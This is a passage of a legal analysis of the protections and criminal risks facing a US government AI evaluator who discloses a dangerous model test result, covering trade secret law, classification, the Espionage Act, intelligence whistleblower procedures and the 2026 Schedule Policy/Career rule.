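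The Freedom of Information Act makes a similar distinction. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to show that disclosure would seriously harm it. An agency's own analysis is not usually "obtained from a person", but it can reveal information that was. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its own comments on Boeing's 737 MAX where they would have exposed Boeing's confidential information.

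Exemption 4 carries no penalties, but it helps show which disclosures are criminal. *CNA Financial* held that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, covers at least as much information as the exemption does. If the agency could properly withhold a detail under Exemption 4, the evaluator should assume that disclosing it without authority is a crime.

### The immunity for reporting violations

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers a narrow immunity. 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) protects a person from liability under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

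To qualify for the immunity, an evaluator would have to suspect a violation of law, because a danger alone is not enough. The test case may involve such a violation, since the developer told the public that its model gave novices little help. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for instance, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The evaluator could report the suspected violation in confidence to the state's attorney general. The immunity would not cover a warning to UK AISI, the EU's AI Office or a reporter.

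It is also uncertain whether the Trade Secrets Act counts as a "trade secret law" here. Its popular name suggests it does, but it covers much more than trade secrets and sits in a different chapter of the criminal code from the immunity. The immunity also applies to liability in court, so it does not by itself prevent the agency from dismissing the evaluator.

### What is public about the testing agreements

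CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. NIST described the original agreements as memoranda of understanding. In its announcement of the May 2026 agreements, NIST wrote that they support "information-sharing" and voluntary product improvements. It did not state their legal form, any secrecy terms, who controls the test results, or whether a developer may review a report before publication.

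The legal form of the agreements could determine how much protection an evaluator has. If they are cooperative research agreements, the statutory ban on disclosing company material applies. If they are only memoranda, their secrecy clauses are contractual promises by the agency, which are even less like a "law" than the regulation in *MacLean* was. The Trade Secrets Act would cover genuine company secrets in either case.

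Developers may control some of the publicity. In its 2025 announcement about OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, NIST referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the security improvements. That would fit an agreement that leaves disclosure to the developer, but it could equally have been a courtesy. An evaluator should ask to see the agreement before any dispute arises, because asking afterwards may alert the managers.

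### Version (b), audience by audience

The answers below assume that an ordinary civil servant in the Commerce Department's testing unit discloses a test result along with the developer's confidential files. They also assume that the employee reasonably believes this material shows a specific danger and that managers ignored the danger.

| Audience | Protection from dismissal | Risk of prosecution |
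|---|---|---|
| Senior manager entitled to see the files | Probably protected | Very low |
| Inspector general | Strong protection | Very low |
| Congress | Probably protected | Low, but unsettled |
| Another US regulator | Probably unprotected | Moderate, lower if the immunity applies |
| Foreign regulator, press or public | Probably unprotected | Highest |

Congress is a much better choice than the press because the whistleblower law's separate provision for Congress restricts only classified information. It is less clear whether the disclosure would be a crime. The evaluator could argue that the Lloyd–La Follette Act's right to inform Congress authorises it, but the FDA reviewers' case did not test that argument because nobody prosecuted them. Asking a committee with authority over the Commerce Department to request the files would be safer than emailing them to a single member's office.

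### Leaving the secret out

The evaluator could avoid most of this risk by turning version (b) into version (a). It could warn that, in a government test, novices using the named model did far better at a dangerous biological task than novices using the internet, and that the developer had publicly claimed otherwise. This warning would include the agency's own result and the developer's public statement, but leave out the developer's data, its safeguard design and the biological protocol.

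In its complaint, GE claimed that the existence of its application was secret. A developer could say the same of a model it has not announced, and an evaluator testing that model could not name it to a reporter without disclosing a secret. In the test case, the developer has announced the model, so its name and existence are public.

A warning can also mislead by leaving out too much. If the evaluator tested a version without safeguards, customers may never get the answers that helped the novices. The evaluator must say this to be honest, but saying it may reveal what the developer supplied. NIST has already disclosed that developers often supply such versions, so the general practice is no secret. The evaluator could say that the result shows what the model can do if someone defeats its safeguards, without describing how those safeguards work.

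The evaluator must also check how the agency calculated its figure. If the agency used the developer's unpublished results as a baseline, a reader who knows the method might be able to work out those results. Giving only the direction and rough size of the effect would lower that risk, but the three factors from the *Chambers* case favor precise warnings about danger, so a vaguer statement could weaken the claim to protection. A figure calculated from the agency's own comparison group avoids this conflict.

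If a safeguard fails because of its confidential design, an evaluator cannot explain the fault without revealing the design, and the explanation might also help an attacker. The evaluator could still tell the press that the safeguard is weak, but the evidence should go to the inspector general or a congressional committee.

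## Thomas Drake and classified findings

An evaluator who gives the press a classified finding, version (c) of the test case, risks prison as well as dismissal. In 2010 the Justice Department tried to imprison Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official who had complained through official channels and later spoken to a reporter. The NSA now matters to AI evaluators too, because its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

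### From the inspector general to the newspaper

Drake joined the NSA's senior staff in 2001. He came to think that Trailblazer, an expensive programme for sifting digital communications, was a waste of money, and that the agency had passed over a cheaper system with better privacy safeguards. He complained to his managers and gave evidence to congressional investigators. In 2002 three retired NSA employees and a congressional aide asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, and Drake became one of that office's main sources. Its audit, finished in 2004, supported much of the complaint. But most of the audit stayed secret, and the NSA did not abandon Trailblazer until 2006.

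By then Drake was talking to a reporter. The government alleged that he was a source for a *Baltimore Sun* series about the NSA in 2006 and 2007, PBS reported. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts. Five were for keeping national defence documents without permission, and the others were for obstructing justice and lying to investigators. He faced up to 35 years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information to the press, and he denied having done so, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

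The case collapsed just before trial in June 2011. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence for several central charges rather than reveal details of the NSA's work on telecommunications, which the judge had ruled Drake needed for his defence, as The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* explains. Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. He admitted taking "official NSA information" from the agency's network and giving it to someone not allowed to have it, according to the plea agreement quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Drake Signs Plea Agreement; Government Attempt to Expand Espionage Act Fails* (2011). He received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. At the sentencing, Judge Richard Bennett likened the government's treatment of Drake to British tyranny before the American Revolution, Aftergood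 (2011) reported.

No court decided that Drake could lawfully talk to a reporter. He avoided prison largely because a trial would have exposed secrets that the government valued more than a conviction. An evaluator's trial might not expose any such secrets. By the time his case ended, Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a news site one classified report on Russian hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison.

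The computer charge Drake admitted may now be harder to bring. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to open a file do not break the computer crime law by using it for a forbidden purpose. An evaluator who discloses a result from their own project therefore has a good defence to that charge, though not to the others.

Even going to the inspector general may have hurt Drake. John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped identify Drake to the leak investigators.

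### How information becomes classified

Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the rules on classification. The current rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification, issued new guidance under it.

Four conditions must hold before an official classifies new information:

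- The official has authority to classify, from the president or by delegation.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls within one of eight subjects, which include intelligence activities, weapons of mass destruction, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to it.
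- The official decides that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Most classified documents never go through this process, because they repeat or paraphrase something already classified and must carry over its marking. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. An evaluator who builds a test from classified intelligence about a weapons programme may therefore have to mark the results as classified even though no senior official has looked at them.

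The order bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment "to a person, organization, or agency", or to restrain competition. A developer is an organisation, so an official who classified the finding in the test case to spare the company a bad launch would break this rule. So would an official who classified it to hide the managers' mistake in closing the file. But the ban depends on motive, and an official can nearly always give a national security reason as well.

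One of Drake's documents shows how hard it is to enforce these limits. J. William Leonard, who had run ISOO under President George W. Bush, was ready to testify for the defence that an NSA email in the indictment contained nothing that deserved classification. After the case ended, he filed a formal complaint asking for sanctions against the officials responsible, but no sanctions followed.

Employees can also challenge a marking themselves. Under the order, anyone who properly holds the information and believes in good faith that its classification is wrong is expected to say so, and retribution for doing so is forbidden. ISOO's regulations say the agency should answer within 60 days. If it has not answered after 120 days, the employee can take the challenge to an interagency appeals panel, whose decisions only the president can overturn. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for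 Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A model due for release in a few weeks would be out long before the panel ruled. The challenge is still worth making because it is lawful, creates a dated record and may persuade the agency to release an unclassified summary.

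### When a finding about a private model qualifies

Although a company owns the model in the test case, government staff produced the finding, which is enough to meet the condition on government control. The subject requirement is also fairly easy to meet. Help with a biological weapon falls under the category of weapons of mass destruction, and a result about hacking would fall under the vulnerabilities of systems.

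The likely damage is more open to dispute, as it was with publishing reports. A bare result gives an attacker no instructions, but it shows which model to try. Under Executive Order 13526, officials must not classify information when there is "significant doubt" about the need to. This favours the evaluator here, but the official decides whether such doubt exists, and judges rarely question that decision.

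Classification also doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own test of the same model, even one that reached the same result, because the government does not control what the company discovered independently. If the company publishes, the evaluator still may not confirm that the government found the same thing, since an official confirmation can itself be classified.

In version (b), an evaluator could make a risky disclosure safer by leaving out the developer's files. That does not work here if the result itself is classified. The result stays classified even if the evaluator paraphrases it without the marking or gives a rough figure instead of an exact one. Only an official with the right authority can clear a summary for release.

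### Nuclear weapons data

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to presidential control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or the production of their explosive material, is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Nobody has to mark it, and the government reads the Act as covering information worked out by private people as well as by federal scientists. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

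For AI testing, this means that a model's answer could be secret even if a commercial product generated it on an ordinary computer. Whether the Act applies this broadly is unsettled, and the constitutional question has remained open since the government dropped its case in 1979. But an evaluator who tests models on nuclear weapons cannot safely assume that an unmarked transcript is unclassified. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country carries up to ten years in prison. The Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect a leak to the press, because Congress itself has prohibited the disclosure.

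### The criminal law

Section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, makes it a crime to give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. Keeping such documents without permission is also a crime, and the main charges against Drake were based on this offence. Each count carries a maximum of ten years in prison. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval intelligence analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a British defence magazine, and rejected his argument that Congress had never meant the law to cover leaks to the press.

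Section 793 does not mention classification. Courts have read "national defense" broadly since *Gorin v. United States* (1941), but they generally require proof that the government held the information closely and that disclosing it could cause harm. A result about biological weapons would probably qualify if an agency had classified it. Even version (a), the unclassified summary, could in theory fall under section 793. Such a case is unlikely, though, because prosecutors in practice rely on classification markings to prove that the information was closely held and that the defendant knew it.

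When a defendant passes on information orally rather than in a document, section 793 also requires that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. An evaluator who left out the biological protocol could argue that they had no such reason. A good motive is not a defence, though some reformers want Congress to make it one.

Section 798 is a narrower and simpler law that covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, the interception of other people's messages. Prosecutors do not have to prove likely harm, and in *United States v. Boyce* (1979) an appeals court held that it does not matter whether the information deserved its classification. Section 798 would not cover a biological finding, but it could cover an NSA test that revealed how the agency breaks encryption. It expressly allows people to give information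 to a congressional committee that lawfully demands it.

Federal employees who share classified findings with UK AISI or the EU's AI Office also risk violating a separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 783. It forbids them to give classified information to anyone they know or have reason to believe represents a foreign government, unless they have specific authorisation. The statute makes no exception for allies. UK AISI may have cleared staff and a joint project with CAISI, but its staff can receive only the classified information that American officials have approved for them.

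People who leak may also be at risk of prosecution for longer. Section 808 of the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would end the time limit for prosecuting certain espionage offences, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### The nondisclosure form and review before publication

Everyone who receives a clearance signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them from it. Signers promise not to give classified information to unauthorised people. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. The form includes a statement, required by Congress, that it does not override existing whistleblower rights, so signers can still use the lawful routes to an inspector general or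 Congress.

People with access to especially sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement. It requires them to submit any writing that touches on that intelligence for review before showing it to anyone without clearance, even after they leave the government. An evaluator at CAISI who did only unclassified work would have signed neither agreement. One who spent six months on an NSA project may have signed both. If so, they would need approval for a magazine article that touched on that intelligence, even years later.

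In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the Court still awarded the government all of his profits because he had broken his promise to let the agency check. An evaluator who published an unpaid warning would have no profits to take, but the government could seek an injunction and cite the breach when it next decided on the evaluator's clearance.

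Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system in court, arguing that reviewers work slowly, apply vague standards and treat favourable writers better. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the Fourth Circuit accepted that they could sue but held that the review requirements were reasonable under *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Reviewers may remove only properly classified material, so an author can contest particular deletions in court. But a ruling would come too late for an evaluator trying to warn about a model due for release next month.

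### Telling Congress

An ordinary civil servant at CAISSI has better access to Congress than an NSA employee. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects the civil servant for giving Congress classified information that shows one of the listed wrongs or dangers, if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. The evaluator could take the biological finding to a member of Congress if the Secretary of Commerce had classified it, but this provision would not apply if the NSA's director had.

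The same result could thus be safe or unsafe to bring to Congress depending on who marked it. The wording refers to classification by an agency's "head", and courts have not settled whether that includes a subordinate using delegated authority. It is also unclear what happens when a CAISSI report takes its marking from an NSA document. The front of the report usually lists both the classifier and the source, and an evaluator should check them before approaching anyone.

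An evaluator who is protected from dismissal still needs a lawful way to hand over the information. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but most of their staff do, and classified material cannot lawfully be shared by ordinary email or in an ordinary office. It is safer to tell a committee's security staff only that a classified concern exists and let them arrange the meeting.

A 1998 law lets employees of intelligence agencies, people on loan to those agencies and their contractors' staff report an "urgent concern" in writing to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head or the Director of National Intelligence, who must pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees within seven days. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still go to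 the committees directly, but must first notify the inspector general, then obtain and follow the director's instructions on doing so securely.

The route's most famous use began on 12 August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Congress learned of the complaint when Atkinson told the committees, and it received the text in late September after a public outcry. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

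Trump's officials still contest the complaint. ODNI's 2026 release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, accuses Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. The law does not require a complainant to have witnessed the events, though second-hand knowledge can be a reason to doubt a complaint. An evaluator who ran the test would have first-hand evidence.

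Congress has since changed the statute. The activity no longer has to fall under the director's authority, and the inspector general has "sole authority" to decide what is an urgent concern. Those changes closed the gap the Justice Department used in 2019, but another soon appeared.

### Nine months without instructions

In May 2025 an intelligence employee completed a complaint involving Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time. It alleged that, for political reasons, someone had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. In June the inspector general's office decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. It then found one not credible and could not assess the other. Also in June, the employee asked for instructions on how to approach the committees. According to a letter from Whistleblower Aid (2026), the non-profit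 representing the employee, the inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly, but no instructions came.

A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, hand-delivered the complaint to congressional leaders on 2 February 2026. In a letter three weeks later, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wrote that the employee still had no instructions and that Gabbard's office had refused to show them the underlying report, citing executive privilege (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

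Gabbard said that her acting general counsel had never told her about the outstanding request. Fox said the intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. Gabbard's office argued that it had kept Congress informed and that the statute sets no deadline for the instructions. It also warned the employee's lawyer that he or his client could face criminal charges for improperly revealing classified material, Newsday reported.

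The lack of a deadline is a serious weakness for an AI warning, because the warning can stop being useful while the employee waits for instructions. The employee also has little leverage, since the statute bars courts from reviewing what the director or the inspector general does under this procedure. Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let the employee go to the committees without instructions if none arrived within seven days. That would solve the delay problem if Congress enacted it, but the employee would still have to guess which ways of contacting the committees count as secure.

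### Does AI danger count as an urgent concern?

A serious or flagrant problem is an urgent concern if it is a matter of national security and relates to the funding, administration or operation of a federal "intelligence activity". Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity also counts. A difference of opinion about public policy does not, and neither does a dangerous commercial model in itself.

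CAISI's biological tests almost certainly don't meet this definition, because CAISI is part of a standards laboratory and was testing a company's product. Its civil servants also can't use the procedure unless they are on loan to an intelligence agency.

The NSA's tests are a closer case. The agency has a large role in the new programme, and *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, defines intelligence activities as everything intelligence agencies may do under it, including the NSA's work protecting sensitive government networks. On that reading, classified testing of cyber abilities fits well. The opposing argument is that the NSA has two missions, intelligence and cybersecurity, and that checking an American company's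 product before release belongs to the second. The Senate bill could strengthen this objection because it would limit the statutory definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. But another part of the bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center provide a test-bed for research that includes pre-deployment tests.

The strength of the case also depends on what went wrong. If an NSA manager closed a file because the sample was small, the inspector general could dismiss the dispute as a scientific disagreement. Version (d), with its two drafts, would be much stronger if the altered report came from an NSA test, because falsifying a classified assessment is plainly a problem in the operation of the activity. It would be stronger still if the lower figure went to Congress.

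Whether a complaint reaches lawmakers may depend on who is inspector general. Fox respected his predecessor's decision but wrote that he would not have found the 2025 complaint urgent, in which case it would never have reached lawmakers, The Republic reported. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. The office that receives an evaluator's complaint may therefore be less independent than the law intended.

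### Protection from retaliation

When Drake complained in 2002, intelligence staff could take concerns to Congress, but no effective law protected them from reprisals. President Obama issued a directive against reprisals in 2012, and Congress passed a statute in 2014. Which law applies today depends on the person's employer, and a separate law covers reprisals that target a security clearance.

| Who or what the law protects | Law | Recipients it covers for classified findings | Remedy |
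|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant at CAISSI | Whistleblower Protection Act | Inspector general, Special Counsel, officials the agency designates; Congress if the conditions above hold | Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court |
| Intelligence employee or contractor | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Responsible managers, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence committees and their members | Agency investigation, then a panel of inspectors general |
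| Service member | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Chain of command, inspectors general, members of Congress, if the communication is lawful | Inspector general investigation and a military records board |
| Security clearance | 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Much the same as for intelligence employees | Agency appeal, then a panel of inspectors general |

All four laws cover warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so intelligence staff do not have to show an urgent concern to be protected from reprisals. An NSA employee who told a member of an intelligence committee about a dangerous model through a secure channel could rely on section 3234 even if the inspector general did not consider the matter urgent. But the president, not a court, enforces that statute, and the panel of inspectors general can only recommend a remedy.

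In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review an agency's reasons for denying a security clearance. An evaluator at CAISI who lost a clearance that the job required could therefore lose the job too, without the board examining whether the stated security concern was real. The clearance statute forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation, but it leaves the decision within the executive branch.

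Lawyers face the same pressure. Mark Zaid, who represented the Ukraine complainant and signed Whistleblower Aid's letter in the 2025 case, sued after the Trump administration revoked his clearance. A judge blocked the revocation in December 2025, and the government appealed. In a brief supporting him, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that courts may review retaliatory clearance decisions. The dispute affects evaluators because they may discuss classified details with their own lawyer only if the lawyer has a clearance and the agency's permission. If lawyers who take these cases risk losing their clearances, fewer will be able to give useful advice.

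### Where version (c) can go

The table covers an evaluator who reasonably believes the finding shows a specific danger, uses secure channels and has not taken documents home. The risk of prosecution applies to both employees.

| Audience | CAISSI civil servant | NSA employee | Risk of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager cleared for the material | Probably protected | Probably protected | Very low |
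| Inspector general | Strong protection | Protected, with a weaker remedy | Very low |
| Congress | Probably protected if the Commerce Secretary classified it; probably not if the NSA did | Protected only with the intelligence committees | Low in a secure committee setting, otherwise unsettled |
| Another federal regulator | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected | Depends on the recipient's clearance and need to know |
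| Foreign regulator | Unprotected | Unprotected | High |
| Press and public | Unprotected | Unprotected | High |

The inspector general is the best place for both employees to start. A CAISI evaluator whose finding the NSA classified can ask the inspector general or the Special Counsel to bring it to the intelligence committees. The evaluator could also tell a committee that a classified report exists, if that fact is not itself classified, and let the committee demand it. Neither route forces anyone to delay the model's release.

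An evaluator who thinks a finding was improperly classified should challenge the classification and keep the finding secret in the meantime. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect public disclosure of information that an executive order "specifically" requires officials to keep secret. An evaluator could argue that this exclusion doesn't cover a finding classified in breach of Executive Order 13526, but would be arguing it after dismissal and perhaps after indictment, and would need to persuade a tribunal that an official's stated fear of a biological attack was a pretext.

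## The 2026 job-protection rule and complaints of retaliation

An agency might dismiss an evaluator for a disclosure that the law protects. Most civil servants at CAISSI can then seek a reversal through the Office of Special Counsel or the Merit Systems Protection Board. But since March 2026, a new rule has let the president move jobs that influence policy outside the jurisdiction of both. People whose jobs are moved must instead complain to lawyers at the agency that punished them.

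### How a complaint normally runs

An evaluator with full civil service protection can appeal a dismissal to the board within 30 days and argue that it was retaliation. The evaluator can instead complain to the Special Counsel, who also handles smaller punishments such as a poor appraisal or a reassignment. Some employees can use a union grievance procedure instead. Choosing one route generally closes the others, so an evaluator should see a lawyer before filing.

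The Special Counsel's staff investigate, try to negotiate a settlement and can take the agency to the board if it refuses one. They can also ask the board to suspend a dismissal for 45 days and then to extend the suspension. If they close the case, or 120 days pass without a decision to seek a remedy, the employee can take the case to the board without them. In the test case, suspending the dismissal is the only relief likely to arrive before the model's release, and it would save only the evaluator's job. The process cannot force CAISSI to publish the finding.

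An administrative judge at the board hears the case. The employee can show that a disclosure contributed to the punishment by proving that the responsible official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards, usually within a year or two. A dated written report makes this fairly easy to prove. The judge also decides whether there is clear and convincing evidence that the agency would have done the same without the disclosure, based on how good its reasons were, how strong a motive its officials had to retaliate, and how they treated similar employees who had disclosed nothing.

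An employee who wins can recover reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, medical costs and compensation for other harm. There is no jury, and punitive damages are not available. An employee who loses can ask the full board to review the decision and then go to a federal appeals court. Whistleblowers may choose a regional appeals court instead of the Federal Circuit, which is how Aviles's tax case reached the Fifth Circuit.

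The board's judges aim to decide a case within about four months, but the later stages can take years. The board lacked enough members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, and by the end nearly 3,800 cases were waiting. Covington, the forester, waited almost a decade for the full board's ruling.

Most complaints fail. Before 2025 the Special Counsel received several thousand complaints a year about prohibited personnel practices, including retaliation, and obtained some favourable result in roughly one in ten. The board's judges dismiss most appeals of all kinds without reaching the merits, often because the board has no power to hear them. Many of the remaining appeals settle, and agencies win about four in five of the appeals that judges decide on the merits. These figures are a rough guide to an evaluator's chances, since weak complaints are common and settlements can range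 from full reinstatement to a small payment. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, counted only three whistleblower wins in more than 200 Federal Circuit rulings between 1994 and 2012. That record helped persuade Congress to let whistleblowers take their cases to the other federal appeals courts.

### Which jobs the new rule can reach

The new job category is called Schedule Policy/Career. President Trump created it in 2020 as Schedule F, President Biden abolished it, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service rules, issued the final rule, which took effect on 9 March 2026. The category covers career jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", a phrase taken from the civil service statutes.

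The administration reads that phrase broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that this reading includes "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals. The category could therefore include an evaluator who helps write NIST's guidance on measuring uplift or briefs a White House office on a test. It would be harder to include someone who only runs experiments.

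Only the president can move a job into the category. He first did so on 3 June 2026, in an order with a 229-page list. Law professor Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions on the list, held by about 8,000 people. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said 97% of the positions were at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The administration had expected to move about 50,000 people. Bednar suspects the administration began with senior managers because their transfers are the easiest to defend in court, and that more transfers will follow.

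The list, published in *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Federal Register, 2026), contains four position descriptions at NIST. All four are for policy advisers, two of them supervisors, and none are for scientists or engineers. The list does not mention CAISI, as the testing unit was then called, but it also does not show which part of NIST the advisers work in, and several people can share one description. It is therefore not public whether anyone at the testing unit has been reclassified.

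A scientific job title does not guarantee protection, since Bednar found epidemiologists and physicians from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list. NIST's staff cannot rely on the agency's separate personnel system either. In *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, Kupor (2026) told agencies in February to hold back jobs filled under agency-specific statutes, but four NIST job descriptions still appeared in June.

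The list may also be growing. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reports that by August agencies were advertising vacancies as Schedule Policy/Career or as planned for it. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the department was looking for more jobs to convert. Because the published list may be out of date, an evaluator should check their own personnel record before disclosing anything.

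### Complaining to the agency's own lawyers

Reclassified employees lose the rights to notice of a dismissal, to reply and to appeal to the board. They also lose recourse to the Special Counsel, because the Whistleblower Protection Act excludes jobs that the government has exempted from the competitive civil service because of their policy character. The exclusion depends on the job's status just before the punishment, so reclassifying an evaluator after a disclosure but before a dismissal could remove the Act's protection against that dismissal. The evaluator could argue that the reclassification was itself retaliation, but would have to link the managers' motive to a decision that the president made.

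Each agency must write its own rules against retaliation. The February version of OPM's *Policy Template* copies the Act's list of protected disclosures almost word for word, including those to Congress and inspectors general. Under the template, an employee must complain to the agency's general counsel within 15 business days. An "unbiased" official in that office should decide within 60 days, and nobody outside the agency reviews the decision. The agency's head or general counsel may reopen it within 15 days. The template does not provide for a hearing or require the agency to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. Agencies may choose other procedures, and OPM revised the template in June, so the Commerce Department's rules could be better or worse.

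OPM argues that protection survives because retaliation is still forbidden and the employing agencies will enforce the ban. "The whistleblower protections are there," Kupor told reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026). He said the rule targets staff who try to "actively thwart" a president's priorities, and that staff remain free to disagree. OPM also points out that Congress exempted policy jobs from the dismissal procedures in 1978. According to the president's June order, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct. The new procedure is also faster, at 60 days, which is half the time an employee may have to wait before taking a case from the Special Counsel to the board.

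Critics reply that a ban gives employees little protection if the accused agency enforces it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM’s New Schedule Policy/Career* contrasts the new system with the board's independent judges, formal record and public decisions. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer quoted in Defense One's *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026), said employees would not even have the right to see the evidence against them. Everett Kelley, who leads the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), predicted in the same article that people who once felt safe reporting waste and abuse would now fear for their jobs.

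The critics have the better argument about enforcement. If the Commerce Department dismissed a reclassified evaluator for telling a reporter about the closed file, a department lawyer would decide whether the department had retaliated, and under the template the Secretary of Commerce could overturn a ruling in the evaluator's favour. OPM's assurance about disagreement is also less comforting for anyone who speaks to the press, because the rule cites leaks to the news media as examples of employees opposing the president, as Bloomberg Government noted.

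### The lawsuits against the rule

Unions and whistleblower groups have challenged the new category in federal courts in Washington and Maryland. They mainly dispute the meaning of the statutory phrase "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating". Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for the Government Accountability Project and a group for current and retired federal employees, argues that Congress meant the phrase to cover political appointees, not career staff. If so, the whole transfer is unlawful. The administration replies that the statute lets the president decide which jobs fit the description.

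The challengers also argue that job security is a kind of property, which the Constitution bars the government from taking without a fair procedure. Bednar thinks this argument is serious but expects it to face a hostile Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, writing that the property right becomes "less clear" if the reclassification is lawful.

No court had ruled on the category's legality by mid-November. In the Government Accountability Project's case, the government asked the judge in August to dismiss the suit for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. The groups responded in October with statements from seven affected employees and asked the judge to let them remain unnamed, which the government opposed. Rapp-Tully expects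 that individual employees may be unable to sue until an agency punishes them. An evaluator may therefore be unable to learn their rights before disclosing a finding.

### The president's power over the board and the Special Counsel

The critics' comparison assumes that the board and the Special Counsel are independent. Congress tried to make them so by allowing the president to remove the Special Counsel or a board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a board member, Cathy Harris, without citing any of these grounds.

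Dellinger won reinstatement from a trial judge, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect in March and he dropped his case. He would probably have lost, because the Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the president must be free to remove an agency's single head. Harris had a better argument because she belonged to a board of three, but the Supreme Court let her removal stand while her case continued. In December 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Congress could not protect her from dismissal.

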